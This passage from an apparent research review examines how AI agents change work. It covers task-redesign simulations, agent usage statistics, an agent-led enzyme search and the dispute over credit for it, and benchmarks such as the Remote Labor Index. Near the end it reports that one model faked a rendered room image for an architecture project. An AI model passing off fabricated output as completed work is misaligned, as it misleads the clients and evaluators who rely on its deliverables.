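Some job titles already reflect AI. "Artificial Intelligence Specialist" entered the census index in 2000. Autor and Thompson mention "forward deployed engineers", who set up software inside a customer's business. US statistical agencies did not recognize this job before 2025. These titles show that AI creates some human jobs, but not how many people hold them.

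It is easier to see what AI might add to existing jobs. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job advertisements. The advertisements give much more detail than an official list. O\*NET lists 13 tasks for economists, while the 2,818 advertisements for economists contained about 24,000. Eight AI models then estimated how much of each task current AI could do.

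The researchers selected 10,000 roles in which AI could do much but not all of the work, and used a language model to redesign them. The model removed the tasks it classified as ones AI could take over, replaced each with a new task, and filled any leftover time with further work. Administration fell from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time. Assurance, which means checking that work is right, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%, mostly because people would review AI output. The leftover time went largely to routine reporting and monitoring.

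After these changes, the roles were about as exposed to AI as before, because the model had replaced work that AI could do with other work that AI could also do, at least in part. The model wasn't shown the exposure scores, and its usual instructions didn't require the extra work to be work that AI does badly, so a manager who aimed for that might do better.

In a second exercise, the model had to cut one post from each of 80 teams. Headcount fell by 6.4%, but the number of distinct roles fell by 17.7% because the model merged overlapping roles. The posts it cut came from junior and middle grades. If employers behaved the same way, there would be fewer, broader jobs and fewer openings for beginners.

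These are a language model's proposals, and Ledingham and colleagues say the proposals don't predict what managers will do. The study also leaves out entirely new jobs. The extra checking is still plausible, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment, freelancers who handed whole parts of their work to AI spent much of their time checking and repairing the results. O\*NET task lists would probably be slow to reflect this change, because checking AI's work could spread through hundreds of occupations before enough people in any one of them wrote it in as a task.

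Whether checking makes up for lost work depends on how much skill the checking takes. Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two office jobs that computers changed over about 40 years. Software took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations. The clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the harder parts, such as tracking and pricing, and left mainly counting and stocking. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment grew 175%.

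Reviewing AI output could become work for experts or for people with less training. If only an experienced lawyer can spot the mistake in a contract, AI will make such lawyers more valuable and leave less for juniors to do. If a checklist is enough, many more people could do the reviewing, for lower pay. An exposure score for the drafting task does not help predict which will happen.

### Will people get the new tasks?

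Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory assumes that people have the advantage in new tasks. The census index of job titles can't be used to test this, because it contains only titles that people gave for their own jobs. If an invention created ten new tasks and machines did nine of them from the first day, the index would show at most one. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may well have created new tasks for machines, but they couldn't measure those tasks.

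People used to have a clear head start on new kinds of work, because a programmer had to spell out every step of a task before a machine could do it, which is impossible when nobody yet understands the task well. Autor and Thompson connect this to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Frey and Osborne expected the same obstacle to protect creative work, but modern AI learns from examples and doesn't need explicit rules.

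Once agents are good at learning unfamiliar work in general, people will no longer get a task just because it is new. This is the main reason to think that agents may take new tasks from the start. Suppose a company invents a service that monitors every supplier's contracts for small changes. In 1995 it would have had to hire and train people, and their job title might eventually have been added to the census index. Now it could write instructions for an agent on the day it had the idea, and people would get the work only if the agent did it badly, cost too much or wasn't legally allowed to do it.

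At the extreme, machines could take on more and more tasks until almost no income went to workers, a possibility the economist Daniel Susskind calls asymptotic task encroachment. Autor and colleagues point out that people might still find work, but their pay for a given amount of work would fall to the cost of having a machine do it, and that cost would keep dropping.

One of Autor and Thompson's two main replies is that people have always been bad at imagining future jobs. Few farmers or factory workers in 1900 could have foreseen millions of software engineers and health technologists. The US now has more than half as many people in data science as in farming, fishing and forestry. They call the belief that there is only so much new expertise to master the "lump of expertise fallacy", and compare it to the old mistake of thinking there is a fixed amount of work to go round.

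The history of new jobs is good evidence that new tasks will exist, but much weaker evidence about who will do them. The jobs that would have surprised people in 1900 all arose when machines couldn't learn. If we can't imagine the work of 2050, we can't be confident that it will suit people better than it suits agents.

They also reply that people will still have to decide which problems AI should solve, what it should aim for and how to apply its output to a particular case. This seems right as long as people want to stay in charge, and some of the work could be highly paid, but it might not employ many people. One person can set goals for many agents, so the result might look like the Civil Service simulation, where teams shrink and are weighted toward senior staff.

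Despite their replies, Autor and Thompson consider a second scenario possible, in which human labor loses its scarcity value altogether. They recall that teams of people and computers briefly beat both the best people and the best computers at chess, until computers improved and a human partner no longer helped. They see signs that customer service may be going the same way. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, and less sure about 2040 and 2050.

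The historical findings also suggest that the outcome depends on which technologies companies and governments choose to develop. New work came from augmenting inventions but not from automating ones. Public spending has also created new work. In 1950, the share of workers in new jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in US counties where the government had large factories built during the Second World War than in similar counties, although there had been no difference in 1940.

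An augmenting invention creates jobs only if people carry out the new service. The fingernail patent led to work for nail technicians because no machine could treat a customer's nails. An equally useful invention in accounting or marketing might now create a service that agents provide, and a patent study would still count it as augmentation. The link between augmentation and human jobs is therefore most likely to last where the work is physical or personal, or where the law requires a human. In office work, whether it lasts depends on how well agents do tasks that nobody has done before.

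## Work by agents that no person had been employed to do

When agents staff a new service from the start, nobody loses a job, so employment figures don't show the work at all. Agents already do some work like this, which no employer had ever paid a person to do. Such work without human precedent comes about in three ways:

- People could do the work, but nobody would pay for it. A software team may want a small tool that saves everyone a minute a day and never find the time to build it.
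- The work is too large or too fast for any workforce. No laboratory could hire enough biologists to read the raw DNA around thousands of candidate genes in a day.
- The work has a purpose only because agents exist, as when one agent checks what another has done.

An exposure index leaves all three out, because it scores only tasks that people already do.

### Work that nobody would pay for

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. On average, the employees estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. Their examples include interactive dashboards, documentation, extra testing and experiments that would cost too much to do by hand. One researcher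 ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked what percentage of the work people currently did with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", which it defined as "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't". Respondents chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%.

Averaging answers given in bands requires a guess about where in the band each person falls, usually the middle. If Anthropic used midpoints, the average of what people had in mind could be anywhere from 17%, with everyone at the bottom of their band, to 37%, with everyone at the top. Respondents also could not answer "none". For example, if half of them chose 0–20%, a quarter chose 20–40%, 15% chose 40–60% and 10% chose 60–80%, the midpoints would average 27%. If everyone in the lowest band meant zero, the average would be 22%.

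The 27% is also an average of people's estimates, which isn't quite the same as a share of the work, because someone who uses Claude for an hour a week counts as much as someone who uses it all day.

A harder problem is that people have to guess what their colleagues, or people the company never hired, would have done to answer the question. One backend engineer used Claude to build a complicated interface that they could not have built alone. They might reasonably say that the interface wouldn't have been built without Claude, but a front-end specialist might have built a simpler version a few months later.

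Two other survey answers give a rough idea of how much this matters. Employees said they used Claude in 59% of their work, so the 27% of that work that nobody would otherwise have done is about 16% of everything they do. They also said they got 50% more done, which makes a third of their current output extra. If both answers are right, about half of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. Without Claude, someone would have done the other half later, or Anthropic might have hired more people to do it, so only that half could directly reduce hiring.

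None of these numbers is reliable enough to apply to other employers. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a post on internal message channels and 64 were among 207 people whom the researchers contacted directly, so keen users of Claude were probably more likely to reply. The answers weren't anonymous, and the respondents work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic acknowledges these limitations.

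The transcript data depend less on opinion than the survey does. Anthropic's classifier labeled 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as "papercut" fixes, meaning small repairs and conveniences that staff say they would normally put off. This category is narrower than the survey's, and people would have made some of the repairs eventually. But the figure supports the claim that inexpensive agent work goes partly to tasks that had never been anyone's top priority.

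### Work too large or too fast for a workforce

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. All of them worked for OpenAI, as staff or contractors. They used automatic classifiers to compare people with personal accounts, people in client organizations and OpenAI's own employees. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

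In the study, nearly 29% of users within OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point during a week in June 2026. The median employee's agents worked a combined 2.5 hours a day, while those of an employee at the 99th percentile worked about 71 hours, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Outside OpenAI, most people still ran one agent at a time.

People are also giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. This estimate resembles the time-horizon measures used to rate AI systems by the length of task they can finish. The share of users with personal accounts who sent at least one request estimated to need eight hours or more of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

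Part of that increase could come from people sending more requests. If one request in a hundred is for an eight-hour task, someone who sends ten requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends fifty has about a 40% chance. The sample was also small, at 0.1% of personal accounts, and covered only people who let OpenAI train on their data.

More importantly, the estimate measures the size of a job, not whether anyone would otherwise have done it. An eight-hour request from a personal account could replace a day of a freelancer's paid work, or it could be for a game that somebody wanted to make for fun. OpenAI's internal figures raise the same difficulty. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output from ChatGPT and Codex in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models produce. This can't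 mean that the company has 13 times as much legal work. OpenAI does not limit its staff's use, so the increase gives some idea of what people delegate when they can use as much as they like.

### The search for unknown enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a search of DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them against viruses, and biologists have turned several into laboratory tools. The search is a better example of scale because the company published a good deal about how it worked.

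Biologists already search these databases with software, but the software sorts what it finds by features that someone chose in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an oddity nobody anticipated goes undetected unless an expert looks at the sequences, so such surveys end with a person going through the results. The databases double in size about every four years, faster than the number of experts grows. Yoon and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted to know whether agents could inspect the sequences.

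Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how researchers gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

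The result that Anthropic publicized came from a side task. An agent reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. In viruses that infect bacteria, the enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme is active and did not know what the system does.

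### Who found it, and why that matters for labor

Biologists disputed the announcement almost at once. In the CNN report *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team in Copenhagen had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had given the search more guidance than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' contribution as "only high-level direction". In the New York Times report reprinted by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that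 its biology team cannot see them.

Another biologist, Lucas Harrington, thought the announcement overstated the finding. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports his view that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery comes from working out what the system does. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more enthusiastic and thought the arrays deserved further study.

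For a labor forecast, who deserves the credit matters less than whether people were already doing this work. If Mestre is right, a university team had reached the same result, so people are paid to find such systems. But no team had been paid to examine so many candidates this closely at once. The agents' coverage was unprecedented, though their work was ordinary genome research in nearly every other respect.

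### Why 19,950 agent-hours is not ten years of lost work

News reports rounded the search to 950 agents and 21 hours. That is 19,950 agent-hours, or ten years of work for one person at about 2,000 hours a year. This number is wrong in several ways as a measure of the labor that AI replaced.

The agent-hours total is probably too high even as a count of agent time, because agents opened sessions during the work and few can have lasted the whole 21.5 hours. The search used 215.6 million tokens, or about three tokens per second for each agent over the full agent-hours, while a language model typically writes tens of tokens per second. At any given time, many sessions must have been finished, not yet open, or waiting for a program to run. Agents also spent some of the time reviewing each other's work, which a human team would organize differently.

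An agent-hour also doesn't equal a fixed amount of human work. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, cites Anthropic as saying that agents could do in hours analysis that takes experts weeks or months. Three months of one expert's time is about 500 hours, or one-fortieth of the agent-hours. A more thorough team that spent an hour on each of the 3,564 families would need nearly two years.

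Most importantly, AI displaces labor only if people would otherwise have done the work. A better estimate would be

$$\text{displaced hours} = p \times h$$

where $p$ is the chance that someone would have paid people to do the work and $h$ is the number of hours that they would have needed. Agent-hours don't appear in it. If $h$ is 500 and the chance is one in ten, the search displaced about 50 hours of expert work, even though agents ran for up to 20,000.

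Neither $p$ nor $h$ comes with the records of an agent's work, and two other cases from 2026 show how differently they can behave.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Companies have always paid programmers to rewrite old software. If a programmer could convert 100 lines a day, the job would take about 21 working years, so even a one-in-ten chance that the company would have paid for it gives an expected two years of displaced work. On these invented but plausible numbers, the rewrite displaced far more labor than the DNA search, although an exposure index would cover this kind of work. It may also have displaced nothing, if nobody would have spent 21 years of salaries on it.

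The music service Deezer has the opposite problem, a huge volume of work with little demand. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. No one would have employed musicians to write most of them. The tracks account for only 1–3% of listening, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, typically faked to collect royalties. If the same rate still applied, genuine listening to AI tracks would be less than half a percent of the total. Counting tracks would therefore overstate musicians' lost work about as badly as counting agent-hours overstates biologists' lost work.

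### Work that exists only because agents do

In the DNA search, the second agent on every task had a job that made sense only because there was a first agent. Research on agents involves a great deal of this. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, built a test for coding agents out of records of real use, and agents did most of the steps:

1. Some agents rebuilt the user's files and software as they had been before the recorded session.
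2. Others replayed the recorded steps to see whether the rebuilt version behaved the same way.
3. Nineteen combinations of a model and its supporting software attempted each of 129 tasks.
4. A judge agent scored every result three times against 11 criteria.
5. Further agents turned the faults into repair instructions, the original models revised their work, and the judge agent scored it again.

The two rounds of scoring total 14,706 runs ($129 \times 19 \times 2 \times 3$). There was nothing to score before coding agents existed, and nobody would hire people to do the scoring that many times now.

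Experts chose the criteria, human annotators scored a sample in three rounds, and reviewers settled doubtful cases. The judge agent matched the human reference scores on whether a result was usable 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for people. Agreement on finer distinctions of quality still needed improvement.

This kind of work grows with the use of agents, so it could become very large without showing up in any statistics about people. How new it is depends on how broadly it is described. Judging whether another agent's program works is a new task, but it is also a form of checking others' work, which software testers and editors have always done. A classifier that had to match this task to an O\*NET occupation would probably choose software testers.

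### Sessions that fit no category

If agents do a lot of work that nobody used to do, some of it should fall outside any list of familiar tasks. The records behind the same test seem to show a lot of such work. Shi and colleagues collected 20,000 sessions from a coding-agent service in June and July 2026 and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label them using 171 categories covering task type, technical field, setting and the user's role. The model assigned no task type to 10,354 sessions, or 52%.

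Shi and colleagues explain that real requests can combine several aims or involve specialized workflows that no single category fits. Some of those workflows may well be new, but there are more mundane explanations:

- Many sessions weren't about code. Of the 5,397 that weren't, about 62% had no task type, compared with 48% of the 14,603 that were. So the subject accounts for some of the gap but not most of it.
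- Some records may not contain enough to go on. When the researchers chose tasks for their test, they had to exclude fragments and requests to continue earlier work whose context they couldn't recover.
- The labeling allowed a blank. A classifier that must always pick the nearest task, like the one behind Anthropic's observed exposure, would have filled in all 10,354.

Messy requests seem to account for more of the blank sessions than new kinds of work do. The list had broad categories, such as programming, and finer ones, such as bug fixing, and the same number of sessions was blank at both levels. An unfamiliar programming job should at least have received the broad label. When the researchers applied the same categories to 1,531 well-described software problems from SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, every problem seems to have received a task type.

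A label doesn't rule out unprecedented work either. A session labeled "feature implementation" might produce a feature that no one would have paid a programmer to write. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how much agent work is new, and it could be too high or too low. It is mainly useful as a warning about the other datasets. Johnston and colleagues also used a fixed list of task types for Codex, and left requests classified as "other" out of their reported shares. Shi and colleagues likewise calculated task shares only from labeled sessions. Both exclusions make sense for describing common tasks, but they remove the cases that would reveal tasks missing from the list.

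### How this work affects people's jobs

Work that takes nobody's job directly can still change what happens to people who have one.

Work that no person had been employed to do can still compete with what workers produce. Most of the AI tracks on Deezer don't replace music that someone would have been commissioned to write, but listeners play them instead of other music. On a service that divides a fixed pool of royalties, fake streams also take money from musicians unless the service catches them. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which probably reduces their share of listening. The effect on musicians therefore depends a good deal on a few platforms' decisions, which a musician's exposure score doesn't reflect because it concerns whether AI can write a song. The small tools that Anthropic's engineers now build for themselves may similarly compete with software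 the company would have bought.

Such work can also create demand for people to supervise agents and follow up on their findings. In Harrington's terms, agents make the easy part cheap, which raises the value of people who can do the hard part. The enzyme search gave Anthropic's scientists 19 reports to read and at least one system to investigate, and people did all the laboratory work. If each report needed a month of experiments, less than a day of searching would create 19 months of work for one scientist. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes validation as a new bottleneck in science because agents can propose ideas faster than anyone can test them.

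It is less clear whether that adds up to many jobs. Somebody has to pay for the experiments, and the paper on the search lists only six researchers for 949 agent sessions. In software, more than half of the staff in Anthropic's survey said that they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and one engineer estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of the job. This suggests that agents need plenty of supervision for now. But Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has already moved on from writing individual requests. Buntz (2026) quotes him as saying "My job is to write loops", meaning small systems that keep an agent working until it meets some condition. Each loop takes over a little of the supervision that a person used to do, and the judge agents in Shi and colleagues' test take over a little of the review.

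Finally, this work can make other work cheaper. Better-tested software and faster internal tools lower costs for everyone who uses them. This is the productivity effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, but here there is no displacement for it to offset. The size of the gain depends on how valuable the extra work is. By definition, it includes a lot of work that employers had decided wasn't worth a person's salary, though some of it may turn out to be valuable, as basic research sometimes does.

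Cheaper inputs could matter most in AI research. Anthropic's team that trains new models used Claude Code mainly to build new features, and much of that work was running experiments the team would not otherwise have had time for. If such experiments lead to better models, work that displaced nobody at Anthropic could change what AI can do in many other occupations.

### The case that most of it is ordinary work

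A sceptic would say that very little of this work is new. Software teams have always made documentation, tests and dashboards. Genome researchers were already searching for unusual enzymes, programmers have always rewritten programs, and people have always written more songs than anyone listens to. Most Codex use is ordinary software work, such as writing code, understanding it and checking changes. Even agents checking other agents resembles quality control. On this view, agents do familiar tasks more often because each one costs less, just as people took far more pictures once digital cameras made each picture nearly free.

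If this work consists mostly of tasks that people already do, only in greater quantity, then O\*NET's list is mostly adequate for describing what agents do. The indices' main weakness is then that they don't measure how much of each task gets done. The elasticity of demand already covers that in principle, so a forecaster would need better estimates of demand rather than a new list of tasks.

Almost every well-documented example so far of agents doing work that no person had been employed to do has a close human counterpart. The clearest exceptions, such as thousands of rounds of scoring by a judge agent, come from research on agents themselves. The other examples are new only in the sense that nobody had paid for that particular piece of work.

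However, much of this evidence comes from methods that would show mostly familiar work almost regardless of what agents did, such as classifiers that sort requests into familiar categories and charts that leave out "other". Unfamiliar jobs are also easier to describe by their resemblance to known ones, as when the work of agents that check other agents is called "quality control".

The argument about quantity is also limited because economists estimate elasticities from things people already buy. When a search that would have taken years of expert time now takes a day of computing, there may be no earlier purchases to estimate from. Forecasters then have to ask what people would want done if it cost almost nothing, and even a complete list of an occupation's tasks was not designed to answer that.

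## New task lists and tests built for agents

O\*NET records what employed people do, and its list changes slowly. In 2025 and 2026 several groups built task lists and tests, mostly with agents in mind, that avoid some of its weaknesses. Each group's choices about what to include largely determine whether its list or test could ever cover work that no person has been employed to do.

### A task list for AI research

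Many forecasters want to know when AI will be able to do AI research without people, because AI progress could then speed up sharply. They usually extend easily measured trends, such as growth in computing power or in the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish. These trends don't show which parts of a researcher's job AI has taken on, so the research group Epoch AI has drafted a list of those parts.

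Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why O\*NET's task list is too broad for AI R&D. The closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks, the first of which is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything an AI researcher does involves software, so this task could mean choosing an experiment, writing its code or fixing a training run that has gone wrong. AI may do one of these well and another badly, but a rater has to give them all a single score.

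Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the stages of a research project at a leading AI company. The "Run" category, for example, covers carrying out training runs and operating finished systems, and is divided into monitoring runs, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping the service for users reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also tried to separate decisions that need "taste", such as whether to scale up a promising training method, because people disagree about how well AI will make them.

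Epoch AI's staff then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional lookups or polishing that don't change how people work |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
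| 5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Like recent occupational indices designed for agents, this scale distinguishes AI helping a person from AI replacing one. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective, but hopes better ratings could give forecasters a trend to extrapolate, such as the share of tasks AI has automated.

That share would depend on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose AI has automated 30 of 60 tasks, or 50%. If Epoch AI then splits ten of the other tasks into three parts each, and AI can't yet do any of the parts on its own, the list has 80 tasks and the share drops to 37.5%, even though AI can do just as much as before. Weighting tasks by the time researchers spend on them would reduce this problem.

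The list comes from a literature review and brainstorming, and Epoch AI has asked AI researchers to point out missing tasks. It also warns that agents may not need some of the listed tasks. For example, human researchers write memos to summarize their results, but agents might share results in other ways. Epoch AI says a list of human workflows "would completely miss the action" if future systems make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

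Epoch AI's staff decide what enters the list, and they could add a task that no person has ever done as soon as they heard of it, but so far they have listed work that people at AI companies do. The rating scale would also handle such a task badly, because it measures how much of a task AI has taken over from people. A task that only agents have ever done would start at 5 and raise the automated share, even though nobody had lost any work.

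### A family tree of work activities

Researchers at MIT have reorganized O\*NET's whole task list into an ontology, a formal catalogue of things and the relationships between them. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) first split tasks that combine several activities. For example, they split "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" into three activities, each with its own place in the catalogue. Language models did most of the splitting and produced 40,825 verb-object pairs, such as "store supplies". Only 15,989 of these were distinct, because many tasks share the same basic activities.

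Cai and colleagues then arranged the activities in a tree with three main branches: thinking (acting on information), doing (acting on physical objects), and interacting with others. They used a dictionary database to decide which verbs are kinds of other verbs, then edited the results by hand. The tree has 39,603 entries, including the original O\*NET tasks.

Each activity in the tree inherits properties from the more general ones above it. If AI can write, it can probably write a report or an email, though there may be exceptions, such as a deeply personal love letter. This could be useful for forecasting. For example, if someone builds a robot that can dress a person, the tree shows that people in different occupations dress patients, children, shop mannequins and dead bodies.

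To see where people use AI now, Cai and colleagues placed 13,275 AI applications from a directory website in the tree, along with industry figures on 20.8 million robots. They found that a few activities dominate:

- About 92% of the applications fell under 6.8% of the activities, and the most common uses included generating images, content and video.
- Floor cleaners made up 76.7% of the robots.
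- Just 1.6% of activities accounted for more than 60% of the estimated market value of AI software and robots. Activities involving information accounted for 72% of the value and physical ones for 12%.

The number of applications rose from 629 in 2021 to 12,399 in 2024, much faster than the number of activities they covered. Many closely related activities still have no application. In one group of 222 activities that involve creating information, 123 had none. Cai and colleagues suggest that AI may not be good enough at these activities, that nobody would pay for an application, or that nobody has thought of one yet.

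Counting products is a rough way to measure what AI can do. As with Stein's count of agent tools, a general-purpose product appears in only one place, and the count doesn't distinguish automation from augmentation. The directory also depends on what developers choose to build and sell.

The bottom of the tree consists almost entirely of activities from O\*NET, so the people who answer O\*NET's questionnaires still largely decide what it includes. Language models and two of the researchers decided how to arrange it. The classifier could still put an AI application that does something unprecedented under a general activity such as "analyze" without tying it to an occupation. That is more accurate than matching it to the nearest O\*NET task, but the count wouldn't show that the work was new. Researchers could look for new work by checking the applications that the classifier leaves at a general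 level because no specific activity fits.

### An exam that starts from official occupations

Ratings and product counts are indirect evidence of what agents can do. *Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), tests agents on pieces of professional work. The team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to cover every field where people produce their work mainly on a computer. They chose the fields in three steps:

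1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, read O\*NET's entries for 1,016 occupations and picked out those with suitable digital work. After the team merged variants of the same occupation, 117 remained.
2. The team grouped the work of these occupations into 51 fields, according to its subject, methods and products.
3. They added digital work that the 2018 occupational classification lacks, using sources such as research plans from US science agencies. This gave them four more fields and extended seven existing ones.

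The finished exam covers 55 fields, from manufacturing to animation. Sun and colleagues estimate that 16 earlier benchmarks together missed 13 of these.

More than 250 experts contributed work they had already done, usually projects that had taken days or weeks. Reviewers checked each proposal, engineers turned it into a test a computer could run, and a committee of experts approved the final version. By June 2026 there were 1,490 test cases, of which 323 still needed final checks. The team published only about 10% of the test cases so AI companies can't train their models on the rest.

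Most of the grading is automatic, so every task needs a result that a program can check, usually against the expert's own work. For example, Sun and colleagues would reject the task of designing a role-playing game with monsters because it has no right answer. They would accept the task of copying an existing game because a program can compare the copy with the original.

An agent passes a task only if it gets full marks. These were the pass rates of three of the best agents in June 2026:

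| Agent | Near-term tasks (67) | At least one task from every field (55) | Hardest tasks (38) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| The researchers' own agent with GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

The 2.6% is a single task. Newer models have come out since, so agents would probably do better now.

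The pass rates also leave out a lot of partly useful work. Codex passed 38.1% of the near-term tasks but earned 64.7% of the available marks. In one case, an agent had to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score. It exported the notes as a music file but apparently not the score or a required screenshot, so it got zero before anyone compared the notes. Requiring complete work is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can replace a worker, but a musician might still have saved time by starting from the music file.

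Sun and colleagues hope that passing the exam will show that agents are ready to do sustained work in a profession. The exam could also help check exposure scores, since the team derived most of its fields from official occupations. But the tier that covers every field has about one task per field, far too few to measure how well agents perform in a particular profession.

Experts and the committee choose what goes into the exam. Their additions go beyond the official list of jobs but still cover only work that people already do. An open-ended search such as Anthropic's hunt for unknown enzymes couldn't become a test case in this form, because no expert has a finished result to compare it with.

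### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients commissioned from freelancers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 self-contained projects in 23 areas of freelance work, including architecture, game development and video animation. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth \$144,000 in total, or \$600 each on average. They represent over 6,000 hours of human work, about 25 hours per project.

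Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the work that a paid professional delivered. In one project, the client wanted a new 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The agent has to do the whole project, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

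When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% (six projects). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in July 2026, a difference of less than one project. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which Hinchcliffe (2026) discusses alongside the index in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, so the best rate today is probably higher.

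Better models explain only part of the increase. In the newer tests, agents had up to 24 hours for each project, a powerful graphics chip when needed, and a second agent that criticized their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was \$50 per project, or \$150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

These limits give a rough idea of whether the agents are worth hiring. If Fable 5 spent its full \$150 on all 240 projects, it would cost \$36,000 to get 38 acceptable results, or nearly \$950 each. The average project is worth only \$600, and someone would still have to check all 240 to find the 38. At \$150 a project, the agent would be cheaper than a person only if its automation rate exceeded 25%. The real cost is lower, since the researchers set the limits so that agents wouldn't reach them too often. A client who could tell in advance which projects suit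 the agent would also do much better. Exposure scores don't measure price or quality.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match people's overall acceptance rate of 3.3% on four earlier models. On two newer models, the judge ranked performance well but accepted two to three times as many projects as people did: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's. Proper evaluation requires opening the work in professional software, which agents still do poorly. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, and an evaluator could tell only by looking at the crude underlying 3D model.

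The agents succeeded slightly more often on projects that took people longer. Forecasts, however, often assume that AI will master short tasks before long ones. That assumption works fairly well for coding, but agents may be unable to transcribe music that a professional can transcribe quickly, and they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Forecasters therefore can't rely on a project's length to predict when AI will be able to do it.

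*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index and two similar tests. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems with better scores to be more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can automate whole professions. A freelancer may also have to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds, and a finished brief leaves out much of that work.

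Clients decided what work to commission, and the researchers chose which projects to use. A new kind of human work could enter the index once a client had paid a freelancer to do it, even if no official classification listed it yet. Work that no person has done can't enter, because there would be no professional result to compare with the agent's.

### What the O\*NET program recommends

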